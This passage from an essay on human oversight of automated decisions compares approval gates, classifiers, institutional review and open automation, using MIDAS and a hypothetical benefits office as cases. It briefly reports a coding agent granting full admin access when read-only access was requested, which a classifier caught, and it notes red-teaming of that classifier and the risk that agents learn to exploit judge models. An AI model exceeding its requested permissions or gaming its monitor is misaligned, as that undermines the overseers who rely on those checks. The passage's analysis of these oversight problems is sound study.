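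Approvers need to be able to refuse without suffering for it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend abolishing output targets and not appointing anyone who benefits from approvals. They also recommend planting errors for approvers to catch, and giving those who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. But they concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to evaluate staff. Approvers might also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully.

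The organisation should then check that a refusal stops the action. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a developer audited an approval queue built to reserve certain decisions for humans, and found that the queue's existence did not show that the human had any power over what happened. The paper suggests following a proposed action through approval, any later changes and dispatch to its lasting effect. A benefits officer could do this by rejecting a test file and checking whether the payment goes out anyway.

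Human review can prevent many errors and still leave far too many. Crootof and Kaminski describe MIDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking their tax refunds and wages if they did not respond. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewed them. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure the reviewers' effect precisely. Either error rate was high enough that replacing the system was more important than improving the review.

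Green doubts that training and better design can fully fix human oversight. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Agencies also want the algorithm to make decisions consistent and a human to make exceptions, but don't say how to balance the two. As Green reads *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores on condition that the scores did not alter their decisions, which would make the scores useless. Green adds that effective oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose.

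Restoring the power to refuse is therefore most promising when decisions are few and serious, and when the approver can get information the system lacks. A doctor who can examine the patient is a better candidate for this power than an officer who sees only the data the system used.

### Moving the check elsewhere

Fixed rules can replace approval where an organisation knows in advance what it wants to allow. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends letting routine work proceed within declared limits and keeping human review for cases where judgement would affect the outcome. Companies have begun to do this. The Singapore Consensus describes OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, as asking for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requiring the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declining some high-risk tasks.

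Rules work less well for general-purpose agents, whose possible actions nobody can list. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that organisations usually restrict such an agent until it fits a conventional risk assessment, which rules out many uses. They suggest that organisations could instead assess an agent more like an apprentice, giving it more freedom as evidence accumulates. But they note that an AI system cannot be answerable for its actions as an apprentice can.

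Claude Code has replaced most approval prompts with an automatic classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, so their administrators could review the change. In Anthropic's test, the classifier had stopped dangerous commands far more often than people did. In one real case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch, which a tired person could easily have missed because the action seemed to match the request.

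Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants such an action must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This combines a fixed rule with the classifier's judgement and lets the user deliberately bypass both.

A developer can improve a classifier for every user at once. Anthropic strengthened this one after Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But a classifier's flaws also affect every user. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI model used to judge another may share the other model's mistakes or agree with it too readily, and that an agent trained on the judge's scores may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

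Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The advice is plausible because a programmer who reviews three production changes a week can give each much more attention than someone facing hundreds of prompts. However, Anthropic's study did not test people who review only rare, serious changes.

A classifier cannot decide whether an office should use an AI system at all. Green proposes that a public agency justify this in writing before it adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, as Green thinks police facial recognition is. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

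- If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most or all of the decisions.
- If the decision needs much judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the remaining cases people should decide by default, and the agency should involve the algorithm only as far as research shows a benefit.

One benefits office may need different arrangements for different decisions. Calculating a payment from a verified income takes little judgement, while deciding whether an applicant had a good reason for missing a deadline takes much more.

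If people are to oversee the algorithm, Green would require evidence that they can. Researchers would test this in experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption. In the second stage, the agency would publish its report and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

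This proposal would make the agency's leaders answer for the choice of system, not just the officer who signs its output. But a council would act too slowly to stop a wrong refusal due tomorrow, and Green concedes that securing strong public participation remains an open problem. The proposal suits public systems that affect many people, preferably applied before the agency buys them. It would make no sense for a programmer working alone.

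Johann Laux, Baum's co-author in the work on gates and switches, asks how to organise oversight if the overseers themselves may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, that people can reasonably trust democratic institutions because their rules assume that officeholders may fail. Laux derives six principles from it:

1. **Justification.** The organisation must show that its overseers are competent, ideally by testing them.
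2. **Periodical mandates.** Outside auditors should rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing one client.
3. **Collective decisions.** Several people are harder to corrupt than one, and their errors may cancel out.
4. **Limited competence of institutions.** No overseeing body should have unchecked power.
5. **Justiciability and accountability.** People need appeals and legal claims for cases where oversight fails.
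6. **Transparency.** The public should be able to learn what the overseers do and how they perform in tests.

The principles can conflict. Rotation may remove auditors just as they have learned the system, and a group can amplify its members' mistakes. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence. He derives them from democratic theory, so an office that adopts them would still need to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

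### Making the approver an adviser

Bagehot's sovereign had the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, and an organisation could deliberately give its approver a similar role. In the benefits office, decisions would go out without the officer's signature. The officer would look for patterns in them and report faults, and might also be able to delay a decision for a day or send it to a manager.

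A right to warn can work without a veto only if the warning arrives while the decision can still change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that an agent that takes an irreversible action before asking has only notified the person. Many ordinary actions are irreversible in this sense. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot undo a data transfer or a binding commitment to another organisation on its own.

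The adviser also needs someone who can change the system and must answer warnings. In the benefits office, a named manager might have two working days to answer each one in writing. If the manager did not answer, the office would stop issuing that kind of refusal automatically. The manager could still overrule the officer, but would have to give a reason.

Warnings are most useful against errors that recur, such as the misread payslips. If the system misjudges a single unusual applicant, a warning helps that person only if the officer can also delay the decision.

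Published experiments with AI agents have mostly tested people who could block an action, so there is little evidence about advisers. In the EU, an adviser who cannot change a decision would probably not count as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the office would also need a legal basis for making the decision automatically.

### Abolishing the step openly

In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer compares universal human review to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Palmer, who works in cyber security, would rely instead on testing before release, live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a misbehaving system. Some reviews could go to a genuinely different AI model. For a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone, Palmer would keep a human who can hear that person and change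 the outcome.

The comparison fits careful review better than nominal approval. The man with the flag kept vehicles at walking pace, but the benefits officer already lets 1,200 decisions through each day, so abolishing the signature would hardly speed up the office. It would free six hours of the officer's time, and the office could stop sending misleading letters. But refusing a benefit can seriously affect an applicant, so Palmer's exception would cover at least some of these decisions.

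Open automation suits decisions that are easy to reverse and are made by a system whose error rate the organisation knows and can accept. The people affected must also be able to notice and challenge mistakes. MIDAS failed this test because it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and treated silence as grounds to proceed. Telling people that a computer had made the decision would not have helped those who never saw the notice.

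Appeals also take time. If 15 of the benefits office's 300 refused applicants appealed each day and each appeal took twenty minutes, hearing them would take five of the six hours the office saved. Some applicants would also trust the decisions less once they knew that no human had made them. An organisation that cannot accept these drawbacks, or is not legally allowed to automate the decisions, may have to stop using the system for them.

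### Reasons to keep a weak approver

An approver who catches few errors may still be useful in other ways. Crootof and Kaminski describe a resilience role, in which a human takes over when the system breaks down. For instance, a benefits officer could make urgent payments by hand during an outage. To stay able to do this, the officer would have to regularly decide some files without the system.

A human may also protect the dignity of the person affected. The strong version of this argument is that a human's presence shows respect in itself, because a decision made only by a machine treats a person as an object. Crootof and Kaminski find a weaker version more palatable, in which dignity depends on what the human does, such as considering individual circumstances or letting the person object. An officer who signs in eighteen seconds does neither, and the office would do more for dignity if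 the officer spent an hour a day on the telephone with applicants.

Human slowness can be useful too. Regulators could slow high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. Suppose a fault made the benefits office's system propose 20,000 refusals overnight. An officer who signed 1,200 a day without reading any would release only 6% of them on the first day, so complaints might expose the fault before most of the letters went out. A limit on automatic decisions per day would have the same effect, so slowness alone is a weak reason to employ an approver.

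Crootof and Kaminski also describe people whose only role is to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. They compare them to "performative royalty" and suspect that many humans in the loop have this role. Others are there to absorb liability. Crootof and Kaminski advise regulators to state the intended role openly, or to make organisations state it. They suggest lighter scrutiny for organisations that describe the role well and penalties for those that refuse or mislead. An office would find it much harder to announce that its officer is there to take the blame than that the officer takes over during outages.

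### Comparing the choices

An organisation can combine the choices, since they suit different decisions:

| Choice | Conditions that favour it | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the power to refuse | Few, serious decisions, and an approver with independent information | Staff time | Some reviewers improve on the system, but many do not |
| Use fixed rules or a classifier | Many similar actions | A flaw affects every user at once | Good results for one coding tool, from its developer |
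| Use an institution | A public system that affects many people | Slow, and cannot stop individual errors | Mostly argument, with precedents from other fields |
| Make the approver an adviser | Recurring errors, and time to correct them | Warnings are easy to ignore | Little direct evidence |
| Automate openly | Reversible decisions, a known error rate and working appeals | More appeals, perhaps less trust, and sometimes no legal permission | MIDAS, as a warning |

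### Redesigning the benefits office

Suppose 60 of the benefits office's 1,200 daily decisions are irreversible in practice, for instance because a refused applicant would lose their home before an appeal could succeed. The officer reads all 60 before they take effect, which takes four hours at four minutes each. The officer spends the other two hours reading 30 of the remaining 1,140, chosen at random. If the law permits, the last 1,110 go out as openly automated decisions with a right of appeal.

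Over twenty working days, the officer samples 600 of the 22,800 reversible decisions. If 2% are wrong, the officer should find about 12 errors. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 600), or about 0.6 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of roughly one point either way. The office could then estimate that between about 1% and 3% of these decisions were wrong, which it could not do from its record of signatures.

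If errors are equally common in all files and the officer catches every error in the files they read, this design stops 1.8 errors a day, the same as reading 90 files at random. But over twenty days it would stop all of the roughly 24 errors in irreversible decisions, while random reading would stop about two of them.

The old routine may have stopped more errors in total than the new design. If the officer caught 15% of the 24 daily errors in eighteen-second glances, the old routine stopped 3.6 a day, twice as many. Most of these would presumably be obvious mistakes, such as a payment with an extra zero. Before it ends the universal signature, the office should therefore add fixed rules that catch such mistakes.

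The office could also use the daily sample as a circuit breaker, pausing automatic decisions whenever three or more of the day's 30 sampled files are wrong. With an error rate of 2%, this would cause a false alarm about once every 46 working days. If a software update raised the error rate to 10%, the rule would have a 59% chance of stopping the system on the first day.

Most ordinary errors would still get through, since the sample would catch 12 of the about 456 errors in twenty days of reversible decisions. A rare fault could escape notice entirely. A fault affecting one reversible decision in every thousand would harm about 23 people in that time, and there would be a 55% chance that the sample included none of their files.

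The design also depends on sorting the files correctly. If the AI system chose the 60 irreversible decisions, it could misread an urgent case and send out the decision unreviewed. A rule based on payment size would be more predictable, but would miss a small payment that somebody needed for rent. Letting applicants flag urgent circumstances would help, though some would not know they could.

The officer will miss some errors too. An officer who overlooked a third of them would find 8 in the sample instead of 12, and the office would report an error rate of 1.3%. The office could detect this by planting files with known errors. Five planted files a day would take twenty minutes and cut the daily random sample from 30 to 25, which would widen the margin of error only from about 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points.

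Finally, the schedule has no slack. The officer would read 15 files an hour for six hours, while New York's proposed limit for cervical slides works out to ten an hour. Reading files is different from reading slides, but the office should compare the share of planted errors the officer catches in the first and last hours of the day. If that share falls sharply, the office needs a second officer or a smaller sample.
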